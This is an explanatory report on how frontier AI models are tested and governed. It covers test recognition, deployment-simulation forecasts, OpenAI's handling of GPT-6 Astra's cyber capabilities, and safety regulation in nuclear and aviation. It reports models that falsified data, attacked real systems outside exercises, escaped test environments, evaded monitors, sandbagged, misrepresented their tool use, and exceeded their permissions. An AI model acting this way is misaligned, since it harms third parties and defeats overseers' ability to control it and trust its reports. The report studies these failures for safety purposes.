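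When asked, the model can nearly always identify a test (first row), but it writes about being tested much less often while doing the task (second row). It might notice a test without writing about it, so the second row probably underestimates how often it notices.

Newer models mention tests more often in their reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo, which had three days to test Astra, judged that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

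The rule of three gives an idea of how much a clean result can lose. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share r of them. Then only (1 − r)n of n clean runs are informative, and the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in use becomes roughly

3 / ((1 − r)n)

For 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% if the model never recognises the test and 0.6% if it recognises half of them. If it recognises 99%, only ten runs are informative, and the exact bound is 26%. A clean result therefore provides perhaps half as much evidence if we count only the tests a model writes that it recognises, and almost none if we count all the tests it is capable of recognising. Treating every recognised test as uninformative is a worst case, since a model may recognise a test and behave exactly as it would anyway.

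Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the setting is simulated, the 12% is much less worrying. AISI doesn't yet know whether this is so, and is running more experiments.

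OpenAI ran its own test of whether models stay within bounds, using unusually hard hacking exercises with two planted targets. It reported in its launch announcement that Astra went beyond the authorised target in 0% of cases, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. AISI's 12%, from a test for much the same fault in the same model, is a good reason to take that caution seriously. A developer who had run only OpenAI's test would have seen no violations by Astra.

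### Hacking tests on the real internet

The people running a test can also be wrong about the setting. Anthropic gave its Claude models exercises, built by an outside company, in which they had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve secret information. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 runs, Anthropic reported three incidents in which models had broken into real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth that its first search had missed.

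Cybersecurity tests usually run without the safeguards used on a released model, because testers want to see the model's full ability and assume it can't reach real systems. When that assumption was wrong, the testers had accidentally deployed the model without safeguards.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It revised that diagnosis in September, after researchers reran parts of the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, but the model's actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, favouring whatever interpretation let it continue.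 Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of AISI's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In that test, the testers had deliberately given it internet access, so fixing the configuration mistake would not have removed the problem.

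Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after writing that the setting was simulated, which was true this time, so the 30% is as hard to interpret as AISI's 12%. But such statements offer little reassurance, because in the earlier incidents models had written the same thing while attacking real systems.

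### Replaying real conversations

If artificial tests are easy to recognise, a developer can test with real conversations instead. OpenAI calls its method *deployment simulation*. As Williams and colleagues describe it, the method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
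2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Use fixed grading instructions to measure how often each known kind occurs. That rate is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, make the same measurements on real traffic and compare.

GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of these replayed conversations to be tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. The fifth step can also prove the developer wrong, which is valuable because few safety tests produce a number that anyone can check later.

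For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They revised the forecasts after the model's release, but before they looked at the results. A selection shows how much the accuracy varied:

| Misbehaviour | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | None |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
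| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3× |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5× across several releases. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay software and the real product, and estimate that a perfect copy of the product would have cut their largest error to about 2.5×.

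The forecasts are accurate enough to be useful, but many of their errors were underestimates, which are the dangerous kind. OpenAI also had a conventional test for nine of the kinds of disallowed content, and the GPT-5.4 forecast was too low for six of those nine and too high for two.

Replay was much better at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink than the conventional tests, which use difficult prompts. Over three releases, the rate of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in 7. But overall, Replay was no more accurate than a forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate than that forecast on 8 of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories that changed substantially, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on those, and nobody knows before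 release which categories will change.

### The forecast for Astra

For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks its employees had given to earlier models. This is harder than replaying a chat, because a coding agent runs commands and changes files. Letting an unreleased model do that on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another AI model imitate the tools' responses, using a reconstructed copy of the files. A judge model then compared each replay with the original and picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a perfect imitation.

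A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking or disabling a monitoring system, in 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks and 34 of Astra's, a drop of 53% that is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Less serious flags fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, although Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often. OpenAI treats the result as one more signal about use inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for the public.

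Astra may have behaved better partly because it suspected it was being tested. It mentioned a test in its reasoning in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check helps, but it can't exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing that down.

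The monitor is a bigger worry because it judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did, so Astra may have received fewer flags partly because the monitor missed some of its misbehaviour. This is less likely for highly destructive actions, which OpenAI's tests suggest are often recognisable without the reasoning. Comparing the models' actions alone would help to settle the question.

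### What replay cannot cover

Replay can't reliably find very rare failures, and OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a million replays have only about a 10% chance of including it. Developers still need targeted tests for such failures, or a way to extrapolate from near misses, such as Jones and colleagues' method.

Old conversations are also a poor sample of new uses. People give a more capable model harder tasks and connect it to new tools, and attackers change their methods in response to its defences. Williams and colleagues caution that their results aren't evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do. No sample of ordinary chats would have contained anything like Anthropic's misconfigured exercises, in which a model worked alone for 10 hours or more.

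Testing with imitation tools leaves another gap in the evidence. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank uses a similar method, simulating customer conversations to screen its AI agents before release. The simulations found failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. But tools that could change a customer's records returned artificial responses, so the simulations couldn't reveal delays, lasting changes or side effects in the real systems.

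Someone also has to notice the misbehaviour in the replies. Replaying conversations with the GPT-4o update would probably have produced plenty of flattery, but OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour might have caught the flattery. So far, the main evidence that this search works is that it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was fairly common and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the search.

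Outsiders can't easily repeat this, because the best conversations to replay are private. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error rose from 1.75× to 2.44×. An independent auditor could still spot a large change in a common behaviour with that level of error.

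## What do AI developers do when they cannot rule out a dangerous capability?

AI companies test a new model partly to show that it can't do certain dangerous things, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. These tests often end without a clear answer. The model may score close to the capability threshold that the company considers dangerous, or the testers may suspect that it could do better with different instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used the rule that if the company can't show that a model is below a threshold, it applies the safeguards for models above it.

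### One score, two decisions

A company could instead wait for proof that the model is dangerous. Suppose the company considers a model dangerous if it can solve at least half of all hacking problems of a certain kind. Its new model solves 88 of the 200 problems in a test, or 44%. The 95% range for its true success rate is about 37% to 51%.

| Rule | What the company must show | Decision at 44% |
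|---|---|---|
| Rule out danger | The whole range is below 50% | Apply the stronger safeguards |
| Prove danger | The whole range is above 50% | Keep the ordinary safeguards |

The two rules lead to different decisions for every score between roughly 43% and 57%. In practice the range is wider, because these figures account only for chance differences in which problems the test includes. If the testers think better instructions could add 10 percentage points, the model has to score about 33% or less before they can rule out the dangerous capability.

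The better rule depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that missing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. The company should then apply the safeguards whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 2%. A company that waits until it is 95% sure the model is dangerous is acting as if unnecessary safeguards were 19 times as bad as a missed danger. That is hard to defend for biological weapons, though it might be reasonable for a capability that can do little harm.

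One weakness of ruling out a dangerous capability is that the developer runs the test. A careless company can clear a model that a careful one couldn't, because it failed to draw out everything the model can do.

### The first uses, in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of safeguards called ASL-3, although it said it had not determined whether the model required them. Its policy required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model but said it could no longer do so for Opus 4. In a small trial, people who had only the internet averaged 25% on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and people who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%. The safeguards included filters for a narrow range of weapons-related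 requests and stronger protection against theft of the model.

OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and other software. It treated the model as "High" risk in biology, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

Both companies had their safeguards ready in time, so neither had to cancel a release. OpenAI had published its plans for biological safeguards in June 2025, a month before it needed them. Following the rule is fairly easy with this kind of preparation, but much harder if a company discovers the problem when a model is almost finished.

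### How company policies word the rule

The policy Anthropic had in May 2025 explicitly said that if the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. Google DeepMind's framework has a similar effect. It sets an alert threshold, a test score below the dangerous level, so that the company has time to respond before a model becomes dangerous.

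OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines its levels by what a model can do. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI applies the levels cautiously. In September 2026, it "precautionarily treated" GPT-6 Astra as High in biology. Astra scored above the threshold on three of four tests, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be informative, and laboratory studies with real people could still change its conclusion.

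The rule protects only against capabilities on a company's list. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a category to test before release, and said it would deal with misuse through its terms of service. Fortune (2025) quotes the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who called this a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Another researcher, speaking anonymously, thought the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. But under the rule, a capability that nobody can test well is a reason for more caution, and dropping the category leads to less.

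### Astra in August 2026

Astra posed a harder problem than the 2025 models because it could be dangerous before anyone outside OpenAI used it. *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that two other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment earlier that summer by exploiting an unknown software flaw. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune (2026).

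A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and turn them into working attacks without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its model Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. It had rated no earlier model above High. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent. It also planned to have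 government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) correctly notes that OpenAI had not yet classified the model's abilities as "critical", although Muncaster's article begins by reporting that it had. OpenAI still had to act, because its rule applied whenever it could not rule out a critical capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until the safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

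OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for the latest models the company meant to release. At publication, its largest planned training run and a significant amount of other work were still on hold. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after new security requirements were in place. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

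### What changed by 1 September

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra had reached the Critical level. Three kinds of evidence had become available or more complete since the first announcement.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that this score was inflated because Astra, after failing to exploit a flaw from 2023, had recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that instead. So OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

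The expert-led tests matter most because they come closest to the wording of the threshold. Besides breaking into the browser described earlier, Astra took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas, since the threshold covers what a model can do without human help.

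The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a security company that tests AI models, reports attempts on real software and hardware with no planted flaws:

| Irregular's predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Overall, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This may be consistent with OpenAI's results despite the apparent conflict, because the two attacked different targets and OpenAI let Astra run for up to 41 hours in total on the browser, with as many as 64 copies helping. There were also only seven Elite challenges, and if we treat them as a random sample of such targets, seven failures still allow a success rate of up to 35%. The difficulty labels are only a rough guide,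 since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

OpenAI chose the cautious reading and counted flaws in a browser and an operating system, plus a few others, as affecting "many" critical systems. A stricter reader could argue that these are too few.

### Releasing a model at the Critical level

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing that the model was at the most dangerous level in its framework. The framework allows a release at that level if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI wanted protection against people using Astra to attack well-protected systems, and against Astra taking unauthorised actions of its own, a danger that also applied inside the company.

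To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests, added automatic checks on its answers, and set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky. It restricted the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, and then to organisations it had vetted under a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack on a known flaw with ordinary access, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on an organisation's defences, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Even vetted users are meant to get little help with the most dangerous requests, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of them.

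OpenAI guarded against unauthorised actions with further training and with monitoring that can pause or stop a task. It treats the training as the main protection because monitoring can miss misbehaviour or catch it too late. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges as a serious weakness that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when told to try, as it did in the sandbagging experiment.

The protection against misuse also has limits. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Despite this big improvement, someone who made ten independent attempts of this quality would get past Astra's refusals at least once about 59% of the time. The automatic checks would then have to stop them. OpenAI accepts that any model of this kind can probably be tricked by some method that works for many different requests,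 and aims to make such a method slow and costly to find.

Safeguards also affect legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its safeguards may slow, pause or stop harmless work, including work unrelated to security. The 2.4% figure also applies to defenders without special access, even if they want to test their own network.

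### The UK test in December

On 1 December, AISI published much stronger evidence that Astra belonged at the Critical level. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with good security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building the network with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

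| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (released in November) | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all twelve runs succeeded, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, with 95% confidence. AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

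The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The result therefore concerns what the models can do, and doesn't measure what an ordinary user could get them to do. AISI still considers the result to support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

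OpenAI announced stricter controls on 7 August and reached its own firm conclusion 25 days later. AISI confirmed that conclusion 116 days after the announcement. If OpenAI had waited for independent proof before tightening controls, Astra would have been on the market for almost three months without the safeguards for its actual level.

One confirmed case can't show how often the rule leads to unnecessary safeguards. In biology, for instance, nobody has established whether the models that companies treated as High in 2025 had reached that threshold.

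### Restricting the users, or stopping the release

In April 2026, Anthropic instead gave only selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete an earlier and easier AISI network test. *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense* names Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan among those organisations. Google also restricted its Gemini 4 Argon model.

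Limiting who can use a model is easier to enforce than limiting what it will do. A company can check a list of customers with ordinary software, whereas Astra's public version depends on automatic checks that judge what a request means, and those checks make mistakes. But a short list of large companies leaves out small hospitals and local governments, which also need to find the flaws in their systems, and attackers can steal an approved customer's account. Neither restriction does much to stop a model from misbehaving without anyone asking it to.

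OpenAI faced that problem in late September, when it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

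Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, says OpenAI delayed the model, while Zeff and IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) report that OpenAI cancelled it. Zeff adds that OpenAI would focus on making its future models safer. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later.

This decision did not involve a new capability threshold. OpenAI's existing safeguards may have been enough for GPT-6.1 Astra's abilities, but those safeguards include the model's own good behaviour. OpenAI requires a high standard of behaviour from any model at the Critical level, so a model that stays within its instructions less reliably has weaker safeguards. The decision also fits OpenAI's commitment, made after the flattering GPT-4o update of 2025, to block a release over problems such as deception.

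| Model | Reason for caution | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out the weapons threshold | Release with stronger safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI had no proof of danger in biology but wanted to be cautious | Release with stronger safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Strong hacking ability | Release to selected organisations |
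| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI judged the Critical cyber level met | Public release, with the strongest cyber functions restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Less honest and less likely to stay within its instructions | No release |

The last option is to keep a model from the public permanently. In November, reports emerged of models that some staff think should never be released. OpenAI had already gone further, according to Fortune, by deactivating the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in. Deactivating a model ends the risk from using it, while withholding it from the public does not if the company still runs it internally.

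### Are the thresholds too vague?

OpenAI's definition of the Critical level depends on words such as "many", "hardened" and "critical" but doesn't put a number on any of them. A company that wants to avoid the safeguards could always argue that a target wasn't hardened enough to count.

The rule of ruling out is a partial answer. If it isn't clear whether a model meets the definition, the company has to treat it as if it does, and OpenAI did this with Astra. But the rule works only if the company admits that the answer is unclear. OpenAI's tests for the Critical level in biology, where the question is whether a model can help experts create a new biological threat, show how much depends on judgement:

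| What Astra had to predict | Best score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which animals' cells certain bat viruses can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra did not reach any of the four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical. That conclusion may well be correct, but OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It also describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. The first score is close enough to its threshold that a slightly different survey, or slightly better instructions for the model, might have changed the result.

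The thresholds are still much clearer than what happens after a model crosses them. "Sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify a numerical limit either. If a company calculated the remaining risk and compared it with a stated limit, as in AISI's example of a safety case, outsiders would have something to check.

Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so the rule of applying the next level's safeguards when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out does not work for a model already at that level. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are both Critical models, although GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's network in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took. OpenAI announced in August that it would extend the framework, partly to reflect the abilities of future models.

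### Companies judging themselves

John Strand, who owns a security company, told Muncaster that AI developers had warned everyone more than a year earlier that safeguards were needed, but then hadn't put them in place themselves. He wants outside oversight because "we cannot simply assume they're going to do the right thing". The Hugging Face break-in supports his view, since OpenAI took a week to learn what its own models had done.

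OpenAI responds by publishing its evidence and bringing in outside testers. This helps because anyone can compare OpenAI's conclusion with Irregular's report, which includes results that don't fully support it. OpenAI also published several unfavorable findings about Astra, such as its ability to evade monitors.

The testers only advise OpenAI, which makes the decision itself. An internal group reviewed a confidential report on Astra's safeguards and made a recommendation, and the company's leaders then determined that the safeguards were good enough. Those leaders had just lost several weeks of development to the slowdown, so they had a strong interest in the outcome. Regulators would have to decide whether the law should require an outside judgement.

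A company that judges its own systems can also choose caution. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release, and lost training time in August. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak as proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution". These decisions are evidence that the rule can affect what a company does even when following it means some loss, but they don't show how the same people would decide if the loss were ten times larger.

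### Danger inside the company

Most product safety rules apply when a product is sold, which is too late for a model that can break into other people's computers during a test. According to Constantin, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments at least three times in the three weeks before the August announcement, each time with safeguards deliberately lowered.

OpenAI's later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, so the public version of a model may be safer than the version its developers use. Astra makes this gap more worrying. OpenAI gave it 22 targets modelled on the kinds of software that help contain models inside the company, and Astra broke into 10, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. OpenAI points out that this software is only a first layer, with other barriers around it.

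A company can't find out what a model can do without running it. When OpenAI realised in August that Astra might be at the Critical level, work with Astra was already under way, and some of it didn't meet the security requirements for that level. Those requirements took effect only once the test results arrived.

The obvious remedy is to start a new model under the strictest controls and relax them only after tests have ruled out the danger. OpenAI has partly done this. It now requires models based on Astra to pass a test of their behaviour before employees can use them, and begins with a period of restricted use. The August controls had evidently not solved the problem, because in late September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models after its agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation.

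### Rivals and open models

Nick Mo, who runs another security company, objects that restrictions hurt the wrong people. He told Muncaster that openly available models already have similar abilities, and that criminals use versions modified not to refuse requests. If so, limiting Astra mainly hurts defenders who would have used it legally.

His premise probably overstates what open models could do in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest released model before Astra, failed every attempt on AISI's network. AISI has so far reported results on that network only for OpenAI's models, so its results don't show exactly how far behind open models are.

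Even so, the lead won't last. In February 2026, AISI estimated that AI models' abilities on its cyber tasks were doubling every 4.7 months, and it later shortened that estimate. At the February rate, a rival whose models were a quarter as capable as Astra would reach its level in a little over nine months. OpenAI's restrictions are worthwhile if defenders use those months to find and fix flaws, which is the purpose of Daybreak Blue. If defenders can't get access or fix flaws too slowly, Mo is right that the restrictions achieve little.

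Competition also pushes developers to loosen the rule. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back a model until the required safeguards were in place, arguing that stopping would not help if its competitors carried on.

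That argument is reasonable for a danger that rivals would create anyway. It partly applies to the extra help a model gives attackers, because an attacker who can't use one company's model may be able to use another's. It is a poor argument when the danger is that a company's own model will escape from its tests. A competitor's carelessness doesn't make that accident less likely, so the company has the same reason to prevent it whatever its rivals do.

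## What do regulators require when the evidence is incomplete?

OpenAI's leaders decided that GPT-6 Astra was safe enough to release. Nuclear power station owners and drug companies can't make that kind of decision alone. Their regulators almost never get complete evidence either, so they have developed rules for what a company may do without it. The rules differ in who has to prove what, whether an outsider checks the proof before release, what partial evidence allows a company to do, and what happens when new evidence arrives.

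| Regime | Who must show what | Outside check | What partial evidence allows | When new evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor software, Britain | The operator, that risk is as low as reasonably practicable | Before operation | Operation, with a capped reliability claim and a backup | The operator revises the safety case |
| Machine learning in aircraft, EU (still guidance) | The applicant, that the system works throughout its ODD | Before certification | Less critical uses, or extra protection | Monitoring in service should detect it |
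| Accelerated drug approval, US | The manufacturer, that a benefit is reasonably likely | Before sale | Sale while a follow-up study runs | The regulator can withdraw approval |
| General-purpose AI, EU and US states | The developer, that it assessed the risk and followed its own policy | Mostly after release | Release, if the developer accepts the risk | The developer updates its documents and reports incidents |

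### Sizewell B and the limit on software claims

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England that began supplying electricity in 1995, has a computer-based protection system that shuts the reactor down in an emergency. British law requires the operator to reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth, and inspectors review the safety case. In 1990 a minister told Parliament that the inspectors would not let the operator load fuel until they had approved the case for the whole protection system (Hansard, 1990).

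The plant needed a computer system that would fail in at most one of every 1,000 emergencies, a probability of 10⁻³, and a separate backup, made of hard-wired circuits instead of a computer, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, 1998). The computer system has four channels, but they all run the same software, so a software mistake would affect all four at once, as on Ariane 5.

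A target of 10⁻³ sounds undemanding, but demonstrating it with 99% confidence takes 4,600 simulated emergencies without a failure. (At 99% confidence, the 3/n of the rule of three becomes 4.6/n.) Each test took about five minutes, which gives these times for continuous testing:

| Claimed failure probability | Failure-free tests needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 16 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 46,000 | 160 days |
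| 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 4.4 years |

In 1991 the inspectors judged that 10⁻⁴ was about the lowest failure probability they could accept a claim of for safety software, and only from an operator that also met a long list of other requirements. They thought nobody had a practicable way to demonstrate 10⁻⁵. Sizewell B needed only 10⁻³, which left a tenfold margin in case their judgement was too generous.

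This kind of cap is called a *claim limit*, and it affects the design of the plant as well as the paperwork. An operator that needs more protection than the limit allows has to build something else, because a better argument about the same software won't be enough.

At Sizewell B that was the hard-wired backup. According to Hansard (1989), the computer system was to cover every fault, and the backup only the "less unlikely" ones. Some invented frequencies show why this can be enough. For a fault that occurs once a year, with both systems available, the expected number of accidents a year is

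1 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 years, with only the computer system available, it is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The first calculation is valid only if the two systems fail independently. Littlewood and colleagues call claims of complete independence between two software systems "not believable", and suggest assuming that a second, different program improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten. If the backup were also software, the first result would therefore be about 10⁻⁴, a thousand times worse. A backup built from simple circuits is much less likely to share a mistake with a computer program, though an error in the specification could still affect both.

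The inspectors also wanted evidence from people who hadn't built the system. At Sizewell B, the buyer's independent assessment took about as much effort as the development, whereas some defence projects limit such work to a few per cent of the development budget. Nuclear regulators from several countries agree that testing the finished code isn't enough, so they also look at how the developers specified, designed and wrote it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates British nuclear sites, published their common position.

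British inspectors still work this way. ONR's current guidance, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), has two main requirements. The developer must show excellent work at every stage of production, and an independent team must thoroughly examine the final system. If that team finds a significant number of faults, fixing them isn't enough, because the faults also cast doubt on how the developer produced the software.

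| Situation | Best failure probability the operator can normally claim |
|---|---|
| A computer-based system without this special justification | 3 in 10 |
| Several minor computer-based systems together, in one accident sequence | 1 in 10 |
| One computer-based safety system with full justification | 1 in 10,000 |

The first row is strict. An operator can claim only that ordinary industrial software works 70% of the time until it justifies a higher figure, though such software surely works more often than that. For the most important safety functions, if the operator needs two different systems and one uses a computer, the other must not.

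The limits are expert judgements, and nobody has measured how often systems with a claim of 10⁻⁴ fail. The best permitted claim is the same as it was in 1991, although computers can now run far more tests. ONR would consider a better figure if software engineering improved enough to justify one. Littlewood and colleagues advised against any use of neural networks in high-integrity systems, because the networks' behaviour can be unpredictable and hard to validate.

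### Neural networks in aircraft

Aviation regulators are now working out how to certify neural networks. They grade software by how bad a failure would be, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety), and the evidence they expect depends on the level. The same network can therefore need very different evidence in different roles. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, give the example of a network that reads airport signs:

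- If it reads the signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, it is level D.
- If it brakes the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, it is level C.
- If it guides an aircraft that taxis itself, it is level B or A.

They found that a developer could meet the existing software standard at level D, but would need additional methods at higher levels. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have since extended this result to level C for some uses. Partial evidence is therefore most useful where a pilot can notice the network's mistakes and has time to correct them.

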